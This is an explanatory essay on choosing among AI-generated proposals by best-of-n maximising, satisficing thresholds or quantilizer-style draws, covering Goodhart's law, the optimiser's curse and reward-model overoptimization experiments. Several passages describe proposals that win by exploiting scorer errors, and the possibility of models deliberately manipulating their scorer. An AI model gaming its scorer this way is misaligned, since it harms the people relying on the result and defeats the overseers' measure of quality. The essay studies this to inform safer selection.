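# Choosing among AI-proposed options: the highest score, a good-enough threshold, or a random draw from the top

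## The decision: many proposals, one imperfect score, three ways to choose

An AI system that proposes options for a decision can usually propose a great many, and someone then has to pick. A proposer, most often a language model, generates candidates, such as plans, programs, or answers to a question. A scorer gives each candidate a number, called the *score* or proxy. The scorer may be a human rater, an automated test, or a reward model (a neural network trained to predict human ratings). An option's *true value* is how good it is by the standard the chooser cares about. The *pool* is the finite set of options available for one decision. The *base distribution* is the set of probabilities with which the proposer generates options, before anyone selects among them.

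The chooser rarely learns the options' true values before deciding. If they did, they would take the best option. Instead, they have to rely on scores that are only roughly right.

Anthropic's September 2025 announcement of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains an example from software engineering. Anthropic reported two results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems. In ordinary use, the model solved 77.2% of them, averaged over ten trials. To reach 82.0%, Anthropic sampled several attempts at each problem in parallel, discarded the code changes that broke the tests visible to the model, and used an internal scoring model to select the best remaining attempt. The selection did not use the benchmark's hidden tests, which determine whether an attempt counts as a solution. Here the score is the scoring model's rating, and the true value is whether the attempt passes the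 hidden tests, at least for someone who wants to do well on the benchmark.

In commercial work the true value comes later and costs more to observe. Li, Liang and Raj (2026), in *MLE Agents*, describe an AI agent at Meta that proposed changes to the model that ranks search suggestions on a large platform. Over 31 days it trained and tested 1,097 candidate changes. The score was a measure of prediction error on stored user data, available a few hours after each launch. What the company wanted was for real people to get more out of search, and it took an online experiment of more than a week to find out whether they did. The final model raised search volume by 0.23%, give or take 0.15. (Search volume is itself a stand-in for something, of course.)

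The project's earlier version used a score based on predicting clicks. That score gave too much credit for searches that were trivially easy to predict, and improvements on it did not reliably carry over to users. The replacement score tracked online results better but did not account for speed, and the winning model made the search page appear more slowly. Li and colleagues report the slowdown alongside the gain and remark that an agent given a pure quality objective will not bring up such trade-offs on its own.

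Google now sells a general-purpose version of this arrangement, called AlphaEvolve. The customer supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a script that returns the numbers for the system to maximise (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). One customer, the payments company Klarna, reports that the system explored nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. This comes from a vendor's page quoting happy customers, so it is weak evidence about quality, but it gives an idea of the scale. Nobody reads 6,000 programs carefully, so the choice rests on the score.

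### Three rules

*S*(*x*) is the score of an option *x*, *V*(*x*) is its true value, and *p*(*x*) is its probability under the base distribution. The pool is *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, in the order the proposer generated them.

*Maximising* means generating *n* options and choosing the one with the highest score, which is the *x*ᵢ for which *S*(*x*ᵢ) = max(*S*(*x*₁), …, *S*(*x*ₙ)). Machine-learning researchers call this best-of-n.

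*Satisficing*, a term the economist Herbert Simon coined from "satisfy" and "suffice", means setting a threshold *c* and accepting an option because it meets that threshold. Usually, the chooser goes through the options in order and stops at the first *x*ᵢ with *S*(*x*ᵢ) ≥ *c*. If no option meets the threshold, the chooser has to ask for more options, lower the threshold or go without. Meta's agent also used a threshold, keeping a change only if it beat a control run by a margin of 0.0005, but it continued searching after each success and kept 325 changes.

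In a *top-fraction draw*, the chooser fixes a fraction *q* between 0 and 1, ranks the options by score, keeps the highest-ranked ones whose base probabilities add up to *q*, and draws one of these at random in proportion to its base probability. An option inside the top fraction has probability *p*(*x*)/*q*, and every other option has probability zero. (If an option straddles the cut-off, only the part of its probability above the cut-off counts.) Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) named this rule the quantilizer, and MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, presents it as a way to make satisficing precise.

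Suppose an AI system proposes ten plans, in the order A to J, with these scores:

| Plan | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 41 | 67 | 12 | 73 | 88 | 55 | 94 | 30 | 79 | 61 |

A maximising chooser takes G, which scores 94. A satisficing chooser with a threshold of 70 turns down A, B and C, then accepts D at 73 without looking at the other six. A chooser drawing at random from the top fraction *q* treats the ten plans as independent draws from the proposer, so each stands for a tenth of the base distribution. With *q* = 0.3, this chooser picks G, E or I with probability one third each, for an average score of 87. With *q* = 0.25, only half of I's tenth is included, so the probabilities are 40% each for G and E and 20% for I.

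A scoring error affects the three rules differently. Suppose the scorer gives J a 99 when it deserved 61. Maximising now selects J with certainty. The top-fraction draw at *q* = 0.3 selects J one time in three, because J has replaced option I in the top three. Satisficing still selects D, but only because J was considered last. If J had been considered first, satisficing would have selected it.

Current AI software includes versions of the first two rules. *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares three ways of settling on an answer when several copies of an AI system run on the same question. "Global Selection" waits for every copy to finish and takes the answer that a judge model scores highest, which is maximising. "First-Valid Early Stopping" returns the first answer that passes a validity check. This is satisficing with a very low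 bar, because an answer passes if the run finished without errors and the output is well formed. "Top-K Selection" waits for *k* valid answers and takes the highest-scoring one, so it is maximising over a smaller pool, although its name sounds like a random draw from the top.

### Goodhart's law

Selecting options by their scores tends to weaken the link between the score and what it stands for. If scoring errors didn't depend on how people used the scores, a roughly accurate scorer would be good enough for most purposes. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a pattern in past data is liable to break down when policymakers start to use it to control the economy. People now apply Goodhart's law to school tests, company targets and machine learning, using the name for several different failures.

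In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four variants. In their model, a regulator has a goal *G* but can observe only a metric *M*, and admits only states of the world where *M* reaches some threshold. Here, the goal corresponds to true value and the metric to the score.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the score is the true value plus a random error, the highest-scoring options will tend to have lucky errors as well as high true values. The survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

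*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when high scores come from a region where the usual relation between score and true value no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone who learned from ordinary weather how much damage to expect at each reading will then underestimate the damage from a hurricane.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the chooser's action changes the relation between the score and the goal. For example, if a builder uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and puts many in one windy place, they slow the wind there and make the model wrong.

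*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with its own aims. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant call only supposedly historical, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people began to breed cobras.

Picking from a finished pool can by itself produce the regressional and extremal forms. The causal form requires an intervention, but the boundary is not always sharp. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting on its score then yields longer answers that are no better. The paper classes this as causal but expects it to look much like the regressional form in experiments. The models it tested were too weak to manipulate their scorer on purpose, as the adversarial form requires, and the paper warns that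 its findings may not hold for models that can.

Regressional and extremal Goodhart call for different remedies, and confusing them can do damage. For the regressional kind, *Embedded Agency* recommends using Bayes' theorem, here to estimate a plan's true value from its score. Suppose that true values average 50, that scoring errors average zero and vary as much as the true values do, and that both follow independent bell curves. The expected true value is then halfway between 50 and the score. A plan that scores 94 is worth 72 on average, and one that scores 88 is worth 69. The chooser should still take the plan that scored 94, but expect its true value to be lower than its score.

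That advice depends on the bell curves. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model, a goal plus an error, and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normally distributed. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous true values, then noise alone makes score and goal negatively correlated among the top scores, and a higher score there predicts a lower true value.

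The discount fails under extremal Goodhart for a different reason. In the simplest model that Manheim and Garrabrant give, the score is off by one constant up to some boundary and by a different constant beyond it. Data from below the boundary can pin down the first constant, but no amount of it gives any information about the second. A chooser can therefore correct the scores of ordinary options perfectly and still have no idea what an extraordinary one is worth. The chooser has to either limit how far selection goes beyond familiar options or gather new evidence about the unfamiliar ones. *Embedded Agency* notes that this problem is also harder to see coming, because the behaviour changes abruptly once selection leaves the typical range.

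### A running example: hospital waiting times

A hospital asks an AI system for plans to cut its waiting times. The scorer is a forecasting model that predicts, in points, how far each plan will reduce recorded waits. A plan's true value is its benefit to patients, measured in the same points. The hospital will learn that value only after running the plan for about a year. All the numbers are invented.

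Nearly all the plans are ordinary, such as evening clinics or better scheduling of the scanners. Their scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each score equals the plan's true value. One plan in 1,000 is an *exploit*, an option that scores very high because it takes advantage of an error in the scorer. For example, a plan might strike patients off the list once they have waited too long. Recorded waits would fall further than under any ordinary plan, but those patients would go untreated.

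| Type of plan | Share of the base distribution | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999 in 1,000 | evenly spread from 0 to 100 | equal to the score |
| Exploit | 1 in 1,000 | 110 | −1,000 |

This example isolates the extremal form of Goodhart's law. The scorer makes no error up to a score of 100, but at 110 its score is too high by 1,110 points. One such exploit undoes the good of twenty average ordinary plans. Real scorers also make errors on ordinary plans, and real exploits vary in how bad they are.

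The flaw is easy to miss. Even if the hospital could establish the true value of 100 randomly chosen plans, there would be about a 90% chance that none was an exploit (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905), and the hospital would then reasonably conclude that its scorer was perfect.

Without selection, the hospital would adopt whatever plan the AI system happened to generate. Ordinary plans are worth 50 points on average, so the expected true value of an unselected plan is 0.999 × 50 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 49.95 − 1 = 48.95 points.

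## Taking the highest score: what it gains and which errors it selects

If the hospital asks the AI system for ten plans and adopts the one with the highest score, the expected true value rises from 48.95 to 80.0 points. If it asks for 100 plans, the expected true value drops to −5.6, and patients would on average be better off if the hospital adopted no plan. Both results depend on how strongly best-of-*n* selects for high scores and on where the scorer makes errors.

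### How strongly best-of-*n* selects

If the options are independent draws and no two tie, the strength of best-of-*n* selection depends only on *n*. An option's percentile is the share of the base distribution that it outscores, so a randomly generated option's percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's percentile is below a given value *u* only when all *n* options are below *u*, which has probability *u*ⁿ. The winner's percentile therefore averages *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.5 for one option, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for 100.

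The derivative of *u*ⁿ, which is *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹, gives the number of times likelier the rule makes an option at percentile *u* than the base distribution did. With ten options, a plan at the very top becomes ten times likelier, and a plan at the median becomes about fifty times less likely. The KL divergence averages the natural logarithm of this ratio over the winners. Among winners, ln *u* averages −1/*n*, so

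KL = ln *n* + (*n* − 1) × (−1/*n*) = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Taking the highest score moves the selection away from the base distribution by 1.40 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits) for ten options, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000. Beyond that, each tenfold increase in the pool adds only about 2.3 nats.

### The optimiser's curse

Regressional Goodhart disappoints people who choose the highest-scoring option, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) works out the consequences for business decisions. A decision-maker ranks several investments by their estimated value. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that the error averages zero for every investment, whatever its true value. Yet if the decision-maker always picks the investment with the highest estimate, it will on average be worth less than estimated.

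Their simplest example has three options that are all worth zero, with scoring errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, so a chooser who trusts it is disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average disappointment grows to 1.54.

The proof needs only two inequalities, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Let *w* be the option with the highest score and *b* the option with the highest true value. Then

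*S*(*w*) − *V*(*w*) ≥ *S*(*w*) − *V*(*b*) ≥ *S*(*b*) − *V*(*b*).

The first step holds because no option is worth more than *b*, and the second because no option scores higher than *w*. The last quantity is the scoring error of *b*, which averages zero because the scores are unbiased. So the winner's score is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed or independent of each other.

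How large the disappointment is depends on the pool. If the options differ a lot in true value, the best one usually wins on merit and luck matters less. Suppose that three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, with the same errors as before. The chooser then picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. (The original article printed 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced this and similar figures to a faulty simulation.)

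Errors that all the options share do less harm than independent errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each score is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser then picks an overrated option. If the errors always agree, the chosen score is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average disappointment is zero. If a hospital's scorer is too optimistic about every plan in a given year, the hospital will expect too large a fall in waiting times, but the error doesn't favour any particular plan.

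The optimiser's curse is related to the winner's curse in auctions. When several oil companies bid for a field that would be worth about the same to any of them, the company that most overestimates the oil tends to win and overpay. The winner's curse involves errors by rival bidders, whereas the optimiser's curse can affect a single chooser with a single scorer.

None of this is yet a reason to choose differently. Suppose the true values vary as well, and true value and error both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winner of a pool of 100 scores 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55 on average. As in the earlier bell-curve example, half of the winner's lead over the average reflects true value, so the winner is worth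 about 1.77, half of what a chooser who took the score at face value would expect.

Taking the highest score is still better than the alternatives. A random draw from the top tenth of the base distribution has an average score of 2.48 and an average true value of 1.24, and an unselected option has an average true value of zero. Even a perfect scorer would raise the average true value of the highest-scoring option only to 2.51. With ordinary noise like this, the optimiser's curse inflates the estimate, but the highest-scoring option remains the best choice.

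In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated picking the highest-scoring of 30 imaginary charities. The charities' true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved, and the scoring errors had a standard deviation of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the top-scoring charity's estimate was typically about 50 lives too high. That charity was still the best one in a narrow majority of runs, and when it wasn't, it was usually among the best three.

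### When a discount changes the choice

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to apply the Bayesian correction described earlier to every score, and to rank the options by the result. If true values and errors follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

*αS*(*x*) + (1 − *α*)*m*, where *α* = 1/(1 + error variance/true-value variance)

and *m* is the average true value before scoring. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every score towards *m*. If *m* and *α* are the same for all the options, shrinkage lowers the high scores without changing their order.

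If some scores are more reliable than others, the plan with the highest score may not have the highest expected value. In the earlier table of ten plans, *α* was 0.5, which made G (score 94) worth 72 on average and E (score 88) worth 69. Suppose the scorer is more accurate on plans like E, with an error variance only a ninth as large. E's *α* is then 0.9, which makes it worth about 84 on average, so the chooser should take E even though G scored higher.

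In a second simulation by titotal, half of the 30 charities were "speculative", with errors four times as large as those of the "grounded" half (a standard deviation of 200 lives instead of 50), although true effects varied equally in both groups. The charity with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and it usually saved fewer lives than the other group's top charity. Always taking the top grounded charity saved nearly twice as many lives as always taking the top speculative one. This follows from the formula. The best of 15 speculative estimates averages about 388 lives, but with *α* = 0.2 only 78 of those are real. The best of 15 grounded estimates averages 194, of which 155 are real because *α* = 0.8. Ranking all the charities by their corrected estimates did better than always choosing from one group.

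An AI system's pool is likely to contain a similar mixture. The scorer will usually have seen many plans like evening clinics and few like an ingenious new referral system, so its errors on the referral system will tend to be larger. Choosing the highest raw score then favours novel plans because of these larger errors, even when the plans are no better.

The chooser also has to know which scores are unreliable. If nobody can tell the speculative charities from the grounded ones, a higher estimate may mean a lower expected true effect. In titotal's setting, an estimate of 225 lives has about a 30% chance of belonging to a grounded charity, and the expected true effect is 86 lives. An estimate of 350 almost certainly belongs to a speculative charity, and the expected true effect is 80. Bell-curve errors of two different sizes are enough to produce this dip. *A normative theory of luck* describes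 a related result from a 2012 model by the management researchers Denrell and Liu. In the model, exceptional success mostly comes from settings where early luck compounds, so it can indicate less merit.

The correction is hard to apply outside a simulation because it requires the variance of the true values and the variance of the errors, and choosers usually see only the scores, which mix the two. Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian solution for this reason. titotal adds that shared errors make the simple formula overcorrect, and that long-tailed errors make the curse worse. The charity evaluator GiveWell doesn't explicitly correct for the curse, according to titotal, but it does multiply some estimated benefits of deworming by 0.13, a discount based on judgement, because they rest on a single experiment.

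### When the errors sit at the top

The hospital's scorer errs only on exploits, and maximising is certain to pick an exploit if the pool contains one. A pool of *n* plans contains no exploit with probability 0.999ⁿ, and then the winner is the best ordinary plan, worth 100*n*/(*n* + 1) on average. Otherwise the hospital adopts an exploit and loses 1,000 points. The expected true value is therefore

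0.999ⁿ × 100*n*/(*n* + 1) − 1,000 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

| Plans generated | Chance of adopting an exploit | Expected score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50.1 | 48.95 |
| 9 | 0.9% | 90.2 | 80.2 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 91.1 | 80.0 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 97.2 | 64.3 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 100.1 | −5.6 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 106.3 | −596 |

The average result peaks at only nine plans. The ninth plan raises the average value of the best ordinary plan by 100/90 ≈ 1.11 points. It also has a one-in-1,000 chance of being an exploit, in which case the hospital loses 1,000 points and forgoes an ordinary plan worth about 90. That risk lowers the average result by about 1.09 points. A tenth plan adds only 100/110 ≈ 0.91 points and carries nearly the same expected loss. With 46 or more plans, the hospital would do better to adopt one at random.

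The expected score rises with each row of the table. Someone who judged the procedure by its scores would see steady improvement and want a larger pool. Occasional checks on how adopted plans turned out wouldn't reveal much either, because at *n* = 100 more than nine out of ten adopted plans are excellent, with an average true value of 99.

In the example with ordinary noise, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 options was clearly the best of the rules compared. Here it does very badly with the same pool size and KL divergence, because the expected true value at the highest scores is different.

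### Experiments with a model in place of human judges

The frequency of real exploits is unknown, so researchers have had to measure by experiment how true value rises and falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI did this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score for an answer, the "gold" score, as the answer's true value. They used this gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the results of such comparisons. These smaller models served as proxies. A language model from the GPT-3 series generated *n* answers to each request, a proxy picked the one it scored highest, and the researchers checked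 that answer's gold score.

Averaged over many requests, the gold score of the winner first rose with *n* and then fell. The researchers fitted this with a simple curve. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over an unselected answer is

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*).

Here *α* is the initial rate of gain (not the shrinkage factor), and *β* sets how quickly further selection reduces that gain. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this form using pools of up to 1,000 answers, and only then tested it on pools of up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. Its predictions held up, which is better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

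Larger proxies had smaller values of *β*, so they withstood stronger selection. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. When a larger model wrote the answers, they started out better and gained less from selection, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tried only two sizes of this model.

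The researchers attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which strong selection reaches answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because with such noise the expected gold score would still rise with the proxy score.

The averages hide a lot of variation. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the top-scoring answer by proxy in a pool of ten was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. In a pool of 100, it was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. In a pool of 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Selection therefore failed at 100 and succeeded at 30,000 on the same question, assuming the gold score is correct in ranking a pothole above a sponge.

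That opinion illustrates the experiment's main limitation, which the researchers acknowledge. The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and gold reward models, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. The two models might also share errors that a person would catch, because they are built in much the same way.

The same paper studied reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. This also led to a rise and then a fall, but the curve had a different form, *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*), and both took much more KL divergence to appear. KL divergence is therefore usable for comparing best-of-*n* pools with each other, but poor for comparing best-of-*n* with training.

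Later work broadly confirmed the pattern but left the exact curve less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined training methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and measured quality by GPT-4's judgement of the answers. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, but a quadratic in *d*, the form that had fitted best-of-*n*, fitted them about equally well.

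The 2022 experiments did not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one and test it with a much larger 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tried pools of up to 8,192 answers on 128 new requests. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that any pool size reached.

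Their theory treats true values as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. Let *K* be the KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons and *p* the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. On average, no selection rule can then gain more than

*σ*√(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The limit in *K* would hold even for a perfect scorer. For 100 options it is 2.69 standard deviations, and the perfect scorer in the example with ordinary noise achieved 2.51. The limit in *M* exists because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* suit the request, and in this model the chooser knows nothing about the others. Real reward models generalise to answers they have never seen, so the formula is a better guide to growth than to exact numbers.

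The peak gold score grew roughly as predicted, in line with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxies trained on noise-free comparisons, √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, while a straight line in *M* explained only 57%. A line in ln *M* explained 99.0%, too close to tell the two apart at that size, but √(ln *M*) fit better in tests with the larger proxies. Either way, returns to data diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln *M*), doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

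The theory explains the ceiling on what selection can gain, and it implies that *K* should grow with ln(*pM*). It doesn't by itself explain the fall beyond the peak. The proof that the ceiling can be reached assumes an ideal proxy, with which stronger selection may stop helping but never does harm. The fall occurs only when the proxy departs from the ideal, as trained reward models do.

### What the expected-utility argument supports

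The oldest argument for maximising assumes the chooser has that ideal proxy, the expected true value of each option given all the available evidence. The expected value of a random draw is a weighted average of those values, which can't exceed the largest of them. So neither a random draw nor a good-enough threshold can do better on average than taking the option with the highest expected true value. The argument measures true value in utility, which already includes a chooser's special dread of disasters, as the −1,000 for an exploit is meant to.

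If the score were equal to an option's expected true value given the comparison data, the chooser should always take the highest-scoring option. Aouad and colleagues prove that, with such a score, the chosen answer's expected score equals its expected true value under every selection rule that relies on those data, so the choice would not disappoint on average.

Real scorers can be unbiased and still fail this condition. Smith and Winkler's unbiased scorer is right on average across all the scores it might give one option, but the expected-utility argument needs a scorer that is right on average across all the options that receive the same score. In the example with 100 options and ordinary noise, the scorer meets the first condition but fails the second, because options scoring 3.55 are worth 1.77 on average. A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's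 reason for preferring the second, which is that the decision-maker knows the scores but not the true values when choosing.

Maximising the score works even when scores are not fully accurate, as long as options with higher scores never have lower expected true value. Ordinary noise of equal size meets this condition, so the curse did not harm the choice in that case. The mixture of grounded and speculative charities violates it in the range where the expected effect falls from 86 lives to 80. The hospital's scorer meets it up to 100 but violates it badly at 110.

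A hospital that knew all this would still maximise expected true value, but it would do so by rejecting every plan that scored above 100. With a pool of 100 plans, it would get about 99 points. Even a small chance that a score of 110 came from an exploit would justify rejecting the plan. Suppose the best ordinary plan scores 99 and another scores 110. By choosing the second plan, the hospital gains 11 points if the plan is genuine and loses 1,099 if it is an exploit. It should therefore reject the second plan if the chance of an exploit is more than 11/1,110, or about 1%.

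That 1% probability is hard to estimate. Experience with ordinary plans can't supply it, and neither can the expected-utility argument, which ranks options for someone who already has the probability. A chooser who has only the score and maximises it anyway is assuming that the probability of such an error is negligible.

A more practical defence of maximising is that stopping early can lose a lot of value. Some goods don't lose their value as they accumulate. If 10,000 people face torture, sparing the last hundred matters as much as sparing the first hundred, and someone who stops at a good-enough number leaves the rest to suffer. The best option may also be far better than a merely good one. A donor who keeps comparing charities might find one that does a hundred times as much good as the first acceptable choice. A sensible maximiser still stops searching when the expected gain from looking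 further no longer justifies the time and resources it would take.

This defence is strong when the chooser can recognise the better option. If the only guide is an imperfect score, looking further risks finding an exploit. For the hospital, that risk is equivalent to losing about 1.1 points per plan, even if generating a plan takes no money or time. A maximiser who knew the exploit rate and allowed for this loss would stop at nine plans, whereas one who counted only the computer time might generate thousands.

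## Accepting the first option that is good enough

If the hospital accepts the first plan that meets a threshold of 80, that plan has an expected true value of 84.6 points. Choosing the highest-scoring plan gives an expected true value of at most 80.2, however large the pool. The advantage of the threshold depends on where it comes from and how the AI system produces its plans.

### Simon's procedure

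Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), described this way of choosing a year before he named it satisficing. His chooser has an *aspiration level*, a psychologists' term for the least that a person will accept. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than 60 years of research, summarise the procedure in three steps:

1. Set an aspiration level.
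2. Examine the options in turn and take the first one that reaches it.
3. If none does within a fixed period, change the level by a set amount and return to step 2.

A hospital might hold out for 95 points, find that none of the first 30 plans gets there, and then settle for 85.

Simon was arguing against "economic man", who knows all his options, attaches a value to every possible outcome and picks the best. He saw no evidence that people can do these calculations in any complicated choice. One of his illustrations was chess. In the middle of a game, the next sixteen moves (eight by each player) can go in about 10²⁴ ways. Simon tried looking only for a move that led to a clearly won position, and in two test positions he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. The saving comes from sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of ranking them all. Once a player has found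 a move that is sure to win, more information can't improve the choice. (In his Nobel lecture, Simon teased economists for insisting that businessmen maximise while settling for theories of their own that were realistic "enough".)

Grading outcomes only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory is crude. Simon considered a house seller who regards anything over $15,000 as satisfactory but would still rather get $25,000 than $16,000. One of his replies was that offers may arrive singly, so the seller has to accept or reject $16,000 without knowing whether anyone will offer more. Another was that each extra dollar may matter less than the last, in which case two grades can be a fair approximation. Only the first reply could justify using two grades at the hospital, because the hospital's points already measure benefit to patients, so an accurate 94 is worth 14 points more than an accurate 80.

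Simon also wanted a rule for goods that have no common measure. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate and how pleasant the work is. A maximiser has to decide how much salary a better climate is worth, but a satisficer can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets them all. In the case of Meta's search-ranking agent, the winning model slowed the search page down, so a strict enough minimum speed would have ruled it out. Each added requirement makes the selection stronger. If one plan in five passes each of three unrelated tests, only one in 125 passes all three.

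According to Artinger and colleagues, whether satisficing gives good results depends on what the chooser knows. It is typically inferior to optimising when the chooser can list every possible outcome and its probability, but when nobody can list the outcomes in advance, simple rules with aspiration levels can outperform elaborate ones. In the online used-car market, one of their examples, virtually all dealers start with a high price and lower it at fixed intervals until the car sells. Dealers with many competitors nearby wait less time before each cut. This suggests that dealers have fitted the rule to their market, but it is weaker evidence that they earn more than they would with another method.

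A hospital with a scorer of unknown weaknesses is in the second situation, because it can't list the ways a bad plan might get a high score. Simon had informally tried a similar problem on students and friends. One option would bring either a very large profit or ruin, with a probability they couldn't compute. They were extremely reluctant to choose from the options he gave them, and tried to invent others that depended less on the uncertain event.

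### Working out the threshold

In an appendix, Simon showed how the house seller can calculate the best acceptance price if the seller knows how likely each offer is on each future day. On any given day, that price equals the average price the seller can expect by rejecting today's offers and choosing optimally afterwards.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for AI proposals. Suppose that scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and, for the moment, that they are accurate. From here on, let *t* be the threshold and *c* the cost, in points, of generating and checking one more proposal. A chooser holding a plan that scores exactly *t* has to decide whether another proposal is worth its cost. The chance that it scores higher is (100 − *t*)/100, and if it does, it is better by (100 − *t*)/2 on average. The expected gain is the product of the two. The chooser should keep searching while this gain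 exceeds the cost, so the best threshold is the one at which they are equal:

*c* = (100 − *t*)²/200, or equivalently *t* = 100 − √(200*c*).

If each proposal deducts 2 points, the threshold is *t* = 100 − √400 = 80. One proposal in five passes, so the search takes five proposals on average and deducts 10 points. The accepted proposal scores 90 on average, which leaves 80 after the deduction. A threshold of 70 would leave 78.3, and a threshold of 90 would leave 75.

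At the best threshold, the chooser is indifferent between accepting a plan worth *t* and continuing to search. Continuing to search must therefore also be worth *t*, which is why the result after costs equals the threshold. The house seller's threshold meets the same condition.

A maximiser who orders a whole pool, with the same deduction per proposal, does worse than the satisficing chooser, who can stop early after a lucky draw and continue after unlucky ones. The maximiser's best pool size is six, for which the top score averages 85.7, and deducting 12 points for the proposals leaves 73.7.

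The best threshold can also fall over time. Suppose a seller receives one offer a day, evenly spread between 0 and 100, and has to take the fourth if he has rejected the first three. Waiting costs nothing, but rejected offers don't come back. The fourth offer is worth 50 on average, so on day three he should accept anything above 50. With that rule, he can expect an average of 62.5 from the last two days, so 62.5 is his threshold on day two. The same calculation gives 69.5 for day one. He set all these thresholds before the first offer arrived, so they don't fall because he is disappointed, though it might look that way to an observer.

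Sometimes the chooser doesn't know what a typical score is. In the secretary problem, which Artinger and colleagues also discuss, candidates appear in random order, and the chooser can only rank each one against those seen so far and can't return to one already rejected. For the best chance of getting the best candidate, the chooser should reject the first 37%, use the best of them as the threshold, and accept the first later candidate who beats it. This rule is less useful for choosing among AI proposals, because the chooser can usually go back to an earlier one.

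In these cases, satisficing is maximising with the cost or limits of search counted. Simon accepted that such calculations were possible in principle, but doubted that people usually had the information they required. The house seller would need to know almost everything about the offers still to come. Simon expected real sellers to start with a high price and adjust it roughly as offers came in. Someone using an AI system is better placed to make the calculation, because they can generate a few hundred proposals to see how the scores are distributed, and they know roughly what each one costs.

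### Whether to take less than the best on purpose

The search-cost argument is about better options that the chooser hasn't found yet. Philosophers have argued over a harder case, in which the better option is already available and takes no extra effort or expense to choose.

Michael Slote argued in 1984 that turning down a better option can be rational. In one of his examples, someone who has had a good lunch declines a free snack from the office refrigerator. They know they would enjoy it, but they are fine as they are. Philip Pettit replied that a person who thinks one option is better has a reason to take it, and that nothing in the description gives them a reason to take the worse one. If the person values moderation or doesn't want to spoil dinner, declining the snack is the best option, and they are maximising.

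Several contributors to *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a collection that Michael Byron edited in 2004, raise the same dilemma. In his chapter, James Dreier accepts satisficing in ethics but rejects it as an account of rational choice. Slote answers that declining the better option isn't irrational just because there is a reason to take it. He compares this to morality, where a generous act can be better than what duty requires without being compulsory.

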